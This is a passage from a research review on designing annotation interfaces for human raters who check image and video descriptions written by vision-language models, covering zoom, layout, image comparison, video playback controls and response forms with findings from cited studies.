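Medical displays combine most of these features. Krupinski writes that radiology and pathology displays usually show the entire image first, at the highest resolution the screen allows, and then let the clinician zoom and pan. In one eye-tracking study, specialists examining cell samples viewed about 65% of the slide at low magnification and concentrated on specific details at higher magnification. Krupinski also warns that accuracy can fall when a reader doesn't zoom, and suggests that software might eventually zoom to the relevant areas automatically.

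For claims about photographs, the same order seems the best starting point. The rater first sees the whole image as large as the screen allows. When she clicks on a claim about text or a small attribute, an enlarged crop opens with a generous margin, and a frame in the whole image shows where the crop came from. For a count or a relation, the view widens to include everything the claim mentions and some surrounding space. She can always zoom by hand. This combination is untested on model outputs, and the main practical problem is that a crop and an overview sharing a laptop screen may both be too small. A key that switches between them at full size would avoid this, and for most single-region claims the rater needs to remember very little between views.

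## Placing the image beside each claim, and comparing two images

A rater who can read the price sign still has to compare it with the claim, and the screen layout determines how far apart the two are. A basic annotation tool puts the image at the top of the page and the description below it, so the rater may have to scroll the image out of view to read a claim. Experiments on learning, data entry and illustrated news stories give some support for keeping the image and the claim close together, but none measured how many grounding errors people catch.

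### Four layouts for ten claims

Suppose the rater checks the ten claims about the fruit stall, each with its own verdict buttons. The counts below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that for each claim she reads the text once, looks at the image once and returns to the text to record a verdict. In the first layout, the image and the text don't fit in the window together. In the second, five claims fit beside the image at a time. The distances run from the claim to the centre of the image, which is either a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 750 high or a crop 300 pixels high. The screen is the same as in the zoom example.

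| Layout | Scrolls | Gaze shifts | Length of each shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image above the text | 21 | 20 | Varies, with a scroll in between |
| Image fixed beside scrolling text | 1 | 20 | About 19° |
| One claim at a time, under the whole image | 0 | 20 | About 11° |
| One claim at a time, under its own crop | 0 | 20 | About 5° |

In the first layout, the rater scrolls down to the first claim, then up and down again for each of the ten claims. If a scroll takes a second, including the time to find her place, that adds 21 seconds per description, or nearly six hours over 1,000 descriptions. Keeping the image on screen while the text scrolls removes almost all of this time, and it doesn't require software to split the text into claims.

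Every layout requires the same number of gaze shifts, because the rater looks at the image and back for each claim. If she forgets part of three claims and rereads them, she makes six more gaze shifts in any layout. In the first layout she also scrolls six more times, so she may rely on her memory instead of rereading.

The crop gives the shortest shifts, but it doesn't show enough to check the claims about the dog and the busy street, so she would have to open the whole image for at least those two.

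### Why distance should matter

The claim that a handwritten sign prices the oranges at £2 a bowl has several parts: the handwriting, the fruit, the price and the unit. The rater has to remember all of them while she looks for the sign in the image. If she forgets some, she may accept the claim after checking only that a handwritten sign shows a price. A short claim such as "the apron is green" is much easier to remember, so layout should matter most for claims with many parts.

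Research on teaching materials fits this prediction. Students learn less from a diagram and a text that refer to each other when the two are far apart, which psychologists call the split-attention effect. *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* sets out the usual explanation, that students use up working memory by dividing their attention between the two sources and mentally combining them.

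In a 2006 meta-analysis, Ginns found that placing text and pictures together had a large effect when the material was complex (d = 0.78) and a small, statistically non-significant one when it was simple (d = 0.28). Here d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection. At d = 0.78, the average student who saw text and pictures together did better than about 78% of those who saw them apart. A later meta-analysis by Cenkci and Schroeder (2018), *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, supports these results.

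These effect sizes measure learning, not error detection, and there is no way to convert them into hit rates. A student has to understand the material and answer questions about it later, whereas a rater can forget each claim after judging it. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, also point out that it isn't clear why the effect occurs. If placing text near the picture helps by reducing the load on memory, raters should benefit too, though perhaps less, since they hold a claim for only a few seconds. If it helps mainly by prompting students to look at the picture at all, it might help with plausible claims that raters would otherwise accept unchecked.

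### Data entry and illustrated stories

Clerks who type up paper forms work more like raters, because they look back and forth between a source and a screen. One data-entry tool cuts a scan of the form into images of single fields and shows them on the screen where the clerk types. In a controlled experiment in Seattle, entering data this way on desktop computers was 28.3% faster than typing from the paper form, and on mobile devices it was 10.8% faster. The researchers detected no loss of accuracy.

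The experiment compared on-screen images with paper forms, though, so some of the gain may come from not having to handle the form or look away from the screen. There is less room for improvement in an annotation tool that already shows the image and text side by side. The clerk also copies a value without having seen anyone else's answer, while a rater has just read "£2" and may see what she expects. The experiment is therefore better evidence about raters' speed than about their errors.

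In *Linking and Layout*, Zhi, Ottley and Metoyer (2019) tested layout and links on a *New York Times* story about immigration with several charts. They recruited 180 people online and analysed the results of 167. Some read the story as one long scrolling page. Others read it as a slideshow, with one section of text on the left of each slide and its charts on the right. Half of each group also had links, so pointing at a sentence highlighted the matching part of the chart, and vice versa. Participants then answered five questions and could return to the story to find the answers.

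Zhi and colleagues report better comprehension with the slideshow, on a score that combines time and accuracy. Readers of the scrolling page also moved between text and charts more often, perhaps because they had trouble matching the two. The comprehension result needs confirmation, because the averages printed in the paper favor the scrolling page, contrary to the paper's text and conclusions.

The links made no clear difference to comprehension. People spent an average of 659 seconds on the story with links, compared with 539 seconds without them. The researchers count the extra time as a sign of engagement, but in an annotation project it would be a drawback. However, participants were told to explore the whole story however long it took, and raters paid per item would be less likely to linger.

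Links did reduce mix-ups on the scrolling page. Zhi and colleagues counted a mix-up when someone reading one section pointed briefly at the chart of a neighbouring section and then came back. This happened 0.89 times per person without links and 0.29 times with them. A rater checking a report with several similar charts could make the same mistake and judge a correct claim against the wrong chart, though this can't happen with a single photograph.

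### One claim at a time in practice

A recent audit of image captions shows what claim-by-claim checking looks like when people do it. Developers of image generators often replace the short texts that accompany web images with long captions written by a vision-language model. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, had a model split the first 64 words of such captions into claims, and two other checks by AI models, which they call judges, compare each claim with the image. Seven unpaid volunteers then checked a sample of the claims in two phases:

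1. The annotator sees the claim and the caption, with the image hidden. She decides whether the caption really makes this claim, whether it is a single claim, and whether the software has given it the right type, such as "count" or "lighting".
2. She sees the same claim and the image, with the caption hidden. She answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain", or says that the claim isn't visual or that she prefers not to answer.

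The annotators didn't know which set of captions a claim came from or how anyone else had judged it.

The first phase keeps the software's mistakes from being counted as the model's. If the software turns "a bag that looks like a dog" into "there is a dog", a rater who sees only the image and the claim will correctly mark the claim as wrong, even though the caption was right. Across the 217 judgments, annotators accepted about 95% of the claims as something the caption said, and about 88% as single claims.

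The second phase shows the annotator only the claim and the picture, to keep the rest of the caption from influencing the verdict. A fluent paragraph about crates, awnings and shoppers would otherwise make a dog under the table seem more likely. Hiding the caption is a sensible precaution, but Oh and colleagues used the same procedure for every claim, so their results can't show whether it raises the hit rate. The two phases also require two judgments per claim. A team with a reliable claim splitter could run the first phase on only a sample.

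| Source of the captions | Judgments | Yes | Uncertain | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues' own captions | 111 | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47 | 70% | 21% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| PixelProse | 39 | 59% | 23% | 15% |

In total, annotators answered "uncertain" 46 times and "no" only 9 times. The image fails to support between 4% and 25% of the claims, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are false. The figure of 0% for the researchers' own captions could likewise be as high as 20%, since 22 of those 111 judgments were uncertain.

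A team that offers an "uncertain" option has to decide what to do with those answers. Oh and colleagues keep them separate from the supported claims. A team could also send them to a second annotator with a larger image. Only 15 of 27 judgments on claims about text in the image were "yes", compared with 30 of 33 on claims about camera angle or framing. Magnification might settle some of the text claims, but it would do little for claims about lighting, where 15 of 25 judgments were "yes", because what counts as "soft light" is partly a matter of opinion.

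The sample is also small, with only 43 claims that had a resolved human verdict. Each AI judge gave the same answer as people on about 84% or 85% of them.

### Agreement between rating templates

Raters who judge small pieces of text agree with each other more often than raters who give one overall score. The best evidence comes from image generation, where the text comes first and raters check whether the generated image matches it. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 108,000 ratings of images from four generators, using four templates. Raters judged each word of the prompt, answered a list of questions drawn from the prompt, gave the image a single score, or chose the better of two images.

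The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures for the first three templates are averages across the four generators.

| Template | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts written to test specific skills |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for each word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| A question for each detail | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| One score for the image | 0.64 | 0.58 |
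| A choice between two images | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Both detailed templates produced higher agreement than the single score for every generator on the prompts written to test specific skills. The advantage of questions over a single score is much less certain on the prompts from existing datasets, where questions produced higher agreement for two of the four generators and lower for the other two. The average also depends heavily on one old generator whose single scores had an alpha of only 0.36.

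Higher agreement doesn't prove that raters catch more errors, and some disagreement has nothing to do with the template. Wiles and colleagues found that raters disagreed about prompts that needed specialist knowledge, such as one naming a brand of soft drink, and about subjective prompts, such as "a futuristic sculpture". Changing the layout also won't make raters agree on whether a street is "busy" unless the instructions define the word.

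Rewriting a text as questions can also introduce errors. One prompt asked for a scene with no cars, but the software generated a question about whether there *were* cars. All four images got perfect scores from the raters who judged words, but only 0.5 to 0.67 from those who answered the questions. The same thing could happen with the claim that no customer is carrying an umbrella, if the interface asks "Is a customer carrying an umbrella?" and treats "yes" as support. It is safer to show the claim as a statement, with the word "no" intact, and ask whether the image supports it.

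### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Checking claims one by one can't reveal omissions, such as a second customer the description leaves out. Oh and colleagues write that finding omissions requires an inventory made from the image. In an annotation tool, the rater could list the main people, objects and text before seeing the description, and software could then look for items that the claims don't mention. This takes extra time and requires a rule about what is important enough to list, since any photograph contains more than a description can cover.

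Contradictions are also harder to notice when claims appear one by one. Suppose the model writes that four paper bags hang from a hook, and later that the five bags are all the same colour. Someone who reads the whole description may spot the conflict without looking at the image. A rater who sees one claim at a time is less likely to notice it, and the second claim may even go to a different rater. She will still catch the error if she checks both counts carefully, but noticing the conflict would have shown her which details needed extra care.

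Raters can't resolve some contradictions from the image. A rater who reads in one sentence that the woman owns the stall and in another that she is minding it for a friend may mark both as uncertain, and the labels will not show that at least one must be false.

A short final step could recover much of this. After the last claim, the interface would show the full description beside the whole image, with the rater's verdicts marked in the text. It would then ask whether any claims conflict and whether anything important is missing. The rater has already read every claim, so this should go quickly. Showing the full text last also keeps it from influencing her verdicts on individual claims.

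### Comparing a picture with its edited version

Some annotation tasks involve two images. Suppose a user asks an image editor to turn the green apron blue. The new picture has a blue apron, but the price on the sign has changed from £3 to £8 and one of the five paper bags has disappeared. The rater can check the apron from the new picture alone, but she has to compare every part of the two pictures to check that nothing else has changed.

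Differences between two images are hard to find when the images are side by side. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares this layout to a spot-the-difference puzzle, in which people have to memorise a detail in one picture while they look across to the same place in the other. If both pictures appear in the same place on the screen and the viewer switches between them with a key, a changed detail appears to jump or vanish. The viewer also has only half as much screen to search.

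Other views combine the two pictures. A translucent overlay shows one through the other. A swipe control puts one picture on each side of a movable divider. A magic lens shows the second picture inside a small window that moves over the first. Software can also compute the differences and mark them.

Little experimental evidence supports design advice on these views. *Comparative Layouts Revisited*, a review of layouts for comparing charts and other data graphics, covers 127 papers, only 15 of which include quantitative user studies. The most relevant experiments used maps, which line up exactly, as a picture and its edited version usually do. *An Evaluation of Interactive Map Comparison Techniques*, by Lobo, Pietriga and Appert, tested five techniques on real maps with six types of planted difference. Its results and those of related work suggest that overlaying maps is more effective than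 placing them side by side. In *Evaluating Interactive Comparison Techniques in a Multiclass Density Map*, by Svicarovic and Parra (2021), 32 people compared maps of car thefts. They performed worst with side-by-side maps and finished fastest with the swipe control and the magic lens.

These results should apply fairly well to a search for unintended edits. The translucent overlay may be an exception, because photographs are full of texture, and two half-transparent photographs of a fruit stall, one on top of the other, would be hard to make out wherever they differ.

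### Flicker, amplification and zoom

Image compression researchers have gone furthest in making small differences visible, because they need people to compare an original photograph with copies that look almost the same. Men and colleagues describe three ways to boost the differences. Zooming enlarges them, artefact amplification multiplies the difference between the two images at every pixel, and flicker alternates the images automatically. They set the flicker to 8 Hz, close to the rate at which human vision is most sensitive to changes in contrast.

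In a small earlier experiment by the same team, flicker was about twice as sensitive as side-by-side viewing. The researchers call this result preliminary, and the setting may explain part of the difference, because people did the flicker test in a laboratory and the side-by-side test online. Their larger study, with seven types of distortion and over 1.7 million responses, found that boosting generally helped people tell similar images apart and reduced the number of ratings needed.

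In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) tested a method developed for JPEG AIC-3, a planned standard for judging high-quality compressed images. Online workers saw two compressed versions of a photograph, each alternating with the original, and either chose the one with the stronger flicker or distortion or answered "not sure". The researchers collected about 440,000 responses in two experiments.

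| | Boosted view | Plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed images | Enlarged twofold, with differences from the original doubled | Unchanged |
| Switching to the original | Automatic, every tenth of a second | By holding a button, at most twice a second |
| Time to answer | 11 seconds, with the images visible for 8 | 30 seconds |
| Distortion level that people detected 75% of the time | About 2 on a scale of 10 | About 4 on a scale of 10 |

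People could therefore detect distortions about half as strong with the boosted view as with the plain view, even though they had less time. When Testolina and colleagues converted the boosted results back to the scale of normal viewing, those results were about twice as precise as the plain-view results. According to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025), the upcoming standard uses the same combination of twofold zoom, doubled differences and 10 Hz flicker.

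The gain does not come from flicker alone, and doubling every difference could account for much of it. Both views showed the images in the same place, so the experiment does not measure how much better either would be than side-by-side viewing. Quality control also mattered a great deal. Testolina and colleagues discarded about 47% of the batches of answers in both experiments because the workers had got more than 30% of the easiest comparisons wrong.

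Switching by hand is the most useful part to copy for checking an edited photograph. A missing paper bag is large enough to see, so the rater needs help finding it. Amplification would mainly add distractions, because most editing software changes many pixels slightly when it saves a picture, and amplifying those changes could make the whole stall shimmer. Automatic flicker at 10 Hz is also unpleasant to watch for hours and can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A key that swaps the pictures instantly, without a blank screen in between, avoids these problems. In the plain view, Testolina and colleagues required workers to press the button at least once before answering, and an annotation tool could do the same.

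In-place comparison depends on the pictures lining up. If the editor shifted or cropped the photograph by a few pixels, everything will seem to move when the rater presses the key, and the rater will overlook the missing bag among the false changes. The software should align the pictures first, or fall back on a side-by-side view with linked zoom, so that enlarging the sign in one picture also enlarges it in the other.

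### Choosing between two generated images

Two images generated from the same prompt usually don't line up. One may show a fruit stall from the front and the other from across the street, so toggling between them or overlaying them doesn't help. The interface has to show them side by side or one after the other.

A rater who only chooses the better image may be weighing a wrong price in one against a missing bag in the other, or may prefer the colours of one. This probably helps explain why, in the data from Wiles and colleagues, raters agreed least when choosing between two images. Another likely reason is that the two images in many pairs were about equally good. Ratings of single images predicted which image people would choose only about 70% of the time, so the two kinds of judgment are not interchangeable.

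An interface for finding grounding errors should ask about each detail of the prompt separately for each image, and leave any question about overall preference until the end. The two images can still share the screen, with a claim such as "five paper bags hang from a hook" between them and a separate verdict for each image. The rater then reads each claim only once to give both verdicts. However, she may judge the images against each other instead of against the claim, and accept four bags on the left because there are only two on the right. A team could test for this by also showing some of the images one at a time and comparing the verdicts.

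## Checking claims about video: scrubbing, timestamps and playback

A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, and the evidence for a claim may appear in only a few of them. The controls for moving through the clip largely determine what a rater sees. No published experiment seems to have compared these controls for people who check model outputs, so the findings below come from research on video labelling, video browsing and medical imaging.

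### Claims that depend on time

Suppose a 60-second video of the fruit stall shows an orange rolling off the front crate and hitting the ground half a second later. A model writes that the man in the cap pays before the orange falls, that he knocks it off with his elbow, that the woman takes ten seconds to pick it up, that she weighs three bags of fruit, and that nobody else touches the oranges. Each claim could be false even though every person and object it mentions appears in the video. A frame with the orange in mid-air confirms that it fell, but not why it fell or whether the man had already paid.

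In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected six models' descriptions of short clips. One of the paper's error categories covers order, timing, duration and repetition. Another covers unsupported claims about causes and guesses about intent and emotion. A third covers camera movement that the model mistakes for something happening in the scene. In one clip of small dark balls on a white surface, the camera moved forward, and the model wrote that the balls were rolling towards the foreground. The annotator changed this to say that they were rolling towards the background.

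*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators, like models, can miss the slight shake of a handheld camera or mistake a hand on the right of the frame for the person's right hand.

### A half-second event in a 60-second clip

The orange is in the air for 15 of the 1,800 frames. If software samples the clip at regular intervals, its chance of catching the fall is the length of the fall divided by the interval, up to 100%. To be sure of catching it, the software has to sample at intervals no longer than the fall.

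| One frame every | Frames from the clip | Chance that one shows the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 | 10% |
| 2 seconds | 30 | 25% |
| 1 second | 60 | 50% |
| Half a second | 120 | 100% |
| Quarter of a second | 240 | 100%, with two frames of the fall |

One frame can show an orange in mid-air, but the rater needs at least two to tell whether it is falling or someone has tossed it up. To see whether the man's elbow touched it, she also needs the frames just before the fall.

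A strip of 12 thumbnails, one every five seconds, will therefore miss the fall nine times out of ten. A strip of 120 is certain to include it but would be hard to use. At 160 by 90 pixels each, six thumbnails would fit across a 1,000-pixel-wide panel, and the strip would become a grid 1,800 pixels high. An orange 40 pixels across in the full-size video would shrink to about six pixels, so the rater could miss it even when looking at the right thumbnail.

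### What each control exposes and hides

| Control | Errors it exposes | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Playback at normal speed | Wrong order, duration or cause; camera movement described as something else | Brief events while the rater is looking at another part of the frame |
| Faster playback | Wrong order of longer actions | Brief events; walking described as running |
| Frame stepping | Wrong order of events that almost coincide; wrong details in a brief event | Wrong speed or duration; slow camera movement |
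| Scrubbing with previews | Wrong scene; objects that never appear for long | Brief events that flash past |
| Thumbnail strip | Wrong setting, people or overall sequence | Anything between two thumbnails; all movement |
| Jump to a timestamp | Wrong object, attribute or action at that moment | Anything that depends on the rest of the clip |

Normal playback is the only control in the table that shows movement as it happened and includes every frame. But each viewing takes a minute, and the rater can watch only one part of the picture closely at a time, so she may miss the orange while following the man's hands as he pays.

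At double speed the fall lasts a quarter of a second, and at quadruple speed it lasts an eighth. At quadruple speed the clip runs at 120 frames per second, so an ordinary screen that refreshes 60 times a second can't show every frame.

People can learn what a video is about from much faster playback. In *How fast is too fast?*, Wildemuth, Marchionini and colleagues (2003) showed 45 people fast-forward versions of videos that kept only every Nth frame. The speeds ranged from 32 to 256 times normal, according to the team's slides, *Fast Forward Study (Fall 02)*. Speed affected how well people recognised objects and actions and understood the gist, and the researchers recommended keeping one frame in 64. At that rate, the stall clip would shrink to 28 frames, with a 23% chance that one of them showed the falling orange.

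How the software speeds up the video also matters. It can skip frames or blend neighbouring ones. In *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization*, Hoferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues (2012) tested these and two newer methods on 24 people, and treated the choice as a trade-off between identifying objects and perceiving motion. An annotation tool might therefore need one setting for checking "the woman holds a melon" and another for "she puts it down".

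Doctors face a similar choice when they review capsule endoscopy videos, which are long recordings from a swallowed camera. A lesion may appear in only a few frames. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* recommends about 10 frames per second when one image is on screen, and a slower speed for the first part of the small bowel. Faster reading saves time but causes a small but measurable drop in detection.

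Software that shortens the recording can save far more time. *New Generation Express View* reports on 126 patients whose recordings doctors read both in full and in a shortened mode. The median reading time fell from 71 minutes to 13, but the shortened mode missed about one in seven of the patients in whom the full reading found something (a sensitivity of 86%). After the doctors reviewed the disputed segments and reclassified some findings, the sensitivity rose to 97%. A fast pass followed by a second look at doubtful segments could also suit video claims, but only if there is a way to flag those segments. In this study, they were identified through a full reading of the same recording, which an annotation team would be trying to avoid.

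*Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) describes a crowdsourcing technique that shows workers items in rapid succession, warns them that they will make mistakes, and works out the true labels from several workers' responses. This may be useful for spotting a dog somewhere in a video, but it is a poor fit for claims about duration or cause, because workers respond to each item as it flashes by.

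Frame stepping, at the opposite extreme, lets the rater determine whether the man's elbow moved before or after the orange did, to within a thirtieth of a second. But stepping through the whole clip at five frames per second would take six minutes, so the rater has to know roughly where to start.

Scrubbing can get her to the fall, but it is less precise in longer videos. On a timeline 900 pixels wide, each pixel covers two frames of the stall clip, so the fall takes up seven or eight pixels. If she drags across the whole timeline in two seconds, the fall is on screen for a sixtieth of a second. In a ten-minute video, each pixel covers 20 frames, and she could drag past the fall without the software displaying it. Preview images help only if the software has saved them at short enough intervals. A timeline that zooms in around the pointer, or arrow keys that step through single frames, would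 give her enough precision, but she would still need to know where to look.

Thumbnail strips are better for sorting videos than for checking them. *The usefulness of multimedia surrogates for making relevance judgments* (2019), a later experiment by the same group, found that people judged whether a video was relevant to them equally well from a grid of stills, a seven-second excerpt or a fast-forward version, but worked most efficiently with the stills. A rater could similarly use a strip to reject a claim that the scene is indoors, but not to accept a claim that nothing fell, because something could fall between stills.

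### Timestamps and the rest of the clip

A timestamp is the video equivalent of a region link. The rater clicks on the claim that an orange falls, and the player jumps to the moment it falls. This should save a lot of searching, but the rater can only use a single timestamp to check claims about that moment.

- "Nobody else touches the oranges" is a claim about all 60 seconds. One timestamp can prove it false, by showing somebody else's hand in the crate, but no timestamp can prove it true.
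- "The first customer is the man in the cap" depends on everything before he arrives. A jump to his arrival skips exactly the part in which an earlier customer would appear.
- "She weighs three bags" needs at least three timestamps, and all three could be right even if she weighs a fourth bag later.

For claims like these, the interface could shade the whole part of the timeline the rater has to watch and mark what she has already played. For a claim about order, it could show both moments and play everything between them. Even for a simple event, playback should start a few seconds early so that the rater sees the elbow as well as the orange. A margin also helps when timestamps are inaccurate, since a still frame from one second too early would show the orange in its crate.

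Models sometimes get times wrong. Khedia and colleagues asked each model to divide its description into timed windows, and 13.4% of the descriptions were divided incorrectly. The most common error was a boundary where nothing had changed. In 3.1% of descriptions, a boundary was in the wrong place.

The interface in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) gives some of this context to experts who check AI-written narration for blind viewers. It shows them three consecutive pieces of narration with the matching film clip, so they can notice when two actions are in the wrong order, which a single piece would not reveal.

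No published user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether linking statements to timestamps helps people catch errors in the statements. A 2026 experiment on feedback for video descriptions showed every participant a time marker on the clips, so it offers no comparison with people who didn't have one.

Indirect evidence suggests that reaching the right moment matters. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about videos of up to five minutes. Some could ask an AI assistant, and for one group the assistant began giving plausible wrong answers in the last of three rounds. In that group, people who hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer were right about 20% of the time in the last round. Those who had watched it were only 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than people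 who had watched it without an assistant.

Participants chose whether to watch, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Still, in that last round, 45% of answers about short videos and 60% of answers about longer ones came from people who hadn't watched the relevant part. A timestamp would make watching that part much quicker, but it could also encourage overreliance if raters treated its presence as proof.

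### Checking a description window by window

The comparison by Khedia and colleagues comes closest to measuring what time-based checking reveals. For each of 196 clips, most about ten seconds long, the models wrote a summary paragraph and a separate timeline of three to five time windows, and the same annotator judged both. The table covers 1,144 descriptions.

| Error | Descriptions with the error marked in the summary | Descriptions with the error marked in a window |
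|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% |
| Camera movement misread | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Unsupported inference, including cause | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Order, timing or duration | 0.3% (4 descriptions) | 1.0% (11 descriptions) |

Of the summaries that annotators accepted, 35.1% came with at least one window that the same person rejected. The timelines had a median of 224 words, compared with 64 to 95 for the summaries, depending on the model, so they had more text that could contain a mistake. That alone could explain why the share with factual errors rose by half, so these results don't show that people notice more when they judge a description in short pieces. Each window also had a field for the camera, which a summary need not mention, and Khedia and colleagues think this accounts for the extra rise in camera errors.

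A fair test would give one group the timeline as a single block of text and another group the same text split into windows, with a way to jump to each one. It should also record how long participants take, which this study did not do.

Errors in order and timing deserve attention even though few were found. A ten-second clip offers little opportunity to get the order of events wrong, and annotators who judge each window separately are not prompted to compare one window with the next.

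### One viewing for many claims

When each claim gets its own screen, as in the claim-by-claim layouts for photographs, a rater may end up watching the same video ten times. Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, measured what this costs. Crowd workers watched household videos of about 30 seconds at double speed and ticked the actions they saw. The researchers varied how many of 52 questions workers answered per viewing. The time for one viewing was

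T = 14.1 + 1.15Q seconds,

where Q is the number of questions. By this formula, ten questions take about 26 seconds in a single viewing and 153 seconds in ten.

| | 1 question per viewing | 52 questions per viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover all 52 questions | 8.6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Actions in the video that workers ticked (recall) | 56% | 45% |
| Ticks that were right (precision) | 81% | 86% |

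Workers with many questions paused and jumped around the video more often, while those with only one seemed to hurry through it. But recall fell sharply with more than five to seven questions, which Sigurdsson and colleagues link to the limits of short-term memory.

To solve this, they had several people answer all the questions and counted an action as present if anyone ticked it. Five such passes took 6.3 minutes and found 85% of the actions, while an improved version of the one-question method took 7.1 minutes and found 67%. Precision was about the same, at 81% and 83%. The advantage over asking a few questions at a time grew with video length and almost disappeared for the shortest clips.

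If workers' misses had been independent, five passes at 45% recall would have found about 95% of the actions. The shortfall suggests that workers tended to miss the same actions, though the comparison is rough because the passes came from a different set of videos.

The saving in viewing time should carry over to checking claims, but the accuracy figures have to be reinterpreted, with each ticked action treated as an accepted claim that the action happens. With 52 questions, workers ticked fewer actions and were right more often when they did, so raters in their position might accept fewer invented events and reject more real ones. The rule that one tick is enough would let an invented event pass whenever a single rater thought she had seen it. Instead, a single objection should be enough to send a claim for review, much as in HalDec-Bench.

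For a description with ten claims, it would be sensible to show about five at a time, play the clip once for each group, and let the rater jump back to specific moments before giving her verdicts. Two viewings of a 30-second clip at double speed take about 14 seconds longer than one.

Two other studies timed people who worked from AI suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), suggested labels cut the average time to annotate a video from 190 to 146 seconds. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), novices writing audio descriptions for easier videos took about 14 minutes to edit one AI system's drafts, 30 minutes to edit another's, and 38 minutes to write from scratch. Shorter times are not evidence of better checking, because people finish fastest when they accept a draft without reading it.

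### Several passes through a CT scan

A rater with time for a second viewing could use it to look at a different part of the picture. Radiologists do something similar when they read CT scans by scrolling through a stack of cross-sections. Ba, Shams and colleagues (2020), in *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, tracked the eyes of 20 readers, most of them trainees, as they searched 15 liver scans of 100 slices each. The researchers had added one to five artificial tumours to every scan, in a clearer and a fainter version. Readers could scroll freely with the mouse wheel and had no time limit.

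Ba and colleagues counted a new pass each time a reader changed direction, then compared the half of readers who made more passes with those who made fewer. Readers who made more passes covered more of the liver and took longer, by about 40 seconds per scan when the tumours were faint. They also found more of the faint tumours and made fewer search errors (tumours they never looked at). The 95% confidence intervals for the search error rate were 6–12% for readers with more passes and 16–21% for those with fewer. The two groups did not differ in how often they looked at a tumour and still missed it. Both groups found nearly all of the clearer tumours.

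These results are correlational because readers chose how to scroll. Ba and colleagues point out that readers who made more passes may have done better because they spent longer, or because they were better at noticing tumours in their peripheral vision. The most experienced radiologist in the study worked quickly and made few passes. Every scan contained a tumour and readers knew it, so they had a reason to keep looking that a rater checking a mostly correct description doesn't have.

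Slices also differ from video frames in that they show different places at one time, so the reader can't get order, speed or cause wrong. An 8-millimetre tumour appears in about four neighbouring slices, and she can find it by scrolling in either direction. A rater can find the orange in mid-air in much the same way, by dragging backwards and forwards through the stall clip, but she has to play the clip forwards to judge whether the man knocked it off.

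The habit of covering a different area on each pass may carry over to checking video claims that something never happens or happens three times. Ba and colleagues write that a causal test would have the same people search with different strategies. With video, raters could watch some clips twice without instructions, and others once for the customers and once for the woman behind the stall. Viewing time would be equal, so any difference in the errors they caught would come from where they looked.

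## Response forms, time per item and fatigue

Once the rater has found the evidence for a claim, she records her verdict. She might answer yes or no, mark the incorrect words, correct them or rewrite the text. Some of these response forms take much longer than others, and the form also affects how much of the image she has to check.

### What each form makes the rater check

Suppose the rater sees the whole description of the fruit stall and a single question asking whether it is accurate. Once she notices the wrong price on the sign, she can answer "no" without looking under the table for the dog. If she has to mark every wrong word, she has to check the rest of the description too. To mark the price as wrong, she only has to be sure that the sign doesn't say £2, but to correct it she has to read that the sign says £3.

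| Form | Her answer for the fruit stall | What the answer doesn't record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no for the whole description | "No" | Which claims are wrong |
| Yes/no for each claim | "No" for the price and the dog | The right price; omissions |
| Marking words | "£2" and "dog" | The right price; omissions; whether she checked the unmarked words |
| Correcting words | "£3" for "£2"; no dog | Omissions; whether she checked the unchanged words |
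| Free rewriting | A new description, perhaps with the second customer | Which changes fix errors and which are matters of style |

Corrections became part of the training data for vision-language models partly because rankings were unsatisfactory. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that people often can't say which of two long responses is better when each has its own mistakes, and that a ranking doesn't tell the model which words were wrong. They instead had annotators correct the false segments in about 1,400 responses. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

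Training on these corrections cut the model's rate of object hallucinations by 34.8%, more than a rival project achieved with 10,000 preference ratings. But Yu and colleagues also started from a different model and used a new training method that gave extra weight to the corrected words, so the response form alone doesn't explain the difference.

Some sentences are neither true nor false. According to *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), a survey, each segment in the M-HalDetect dataset is labelled accurate, inaccurate or analytical, and training treats analytical segments as neutral. A label like "analytical" would let a rater classify "the stall seems popular" without having to call it correct or wrong.

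### Marking and correcting translations

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) directly compared marking errors with correcting them in machine translation, though people there check a text against another text instead of an image. Ten people, mostly translation students, checked English talks that software had translated into German. Each person marked errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose either method for each of a third 100. Correcting took about five times as long as marking, or 42 seconds more per sentence.

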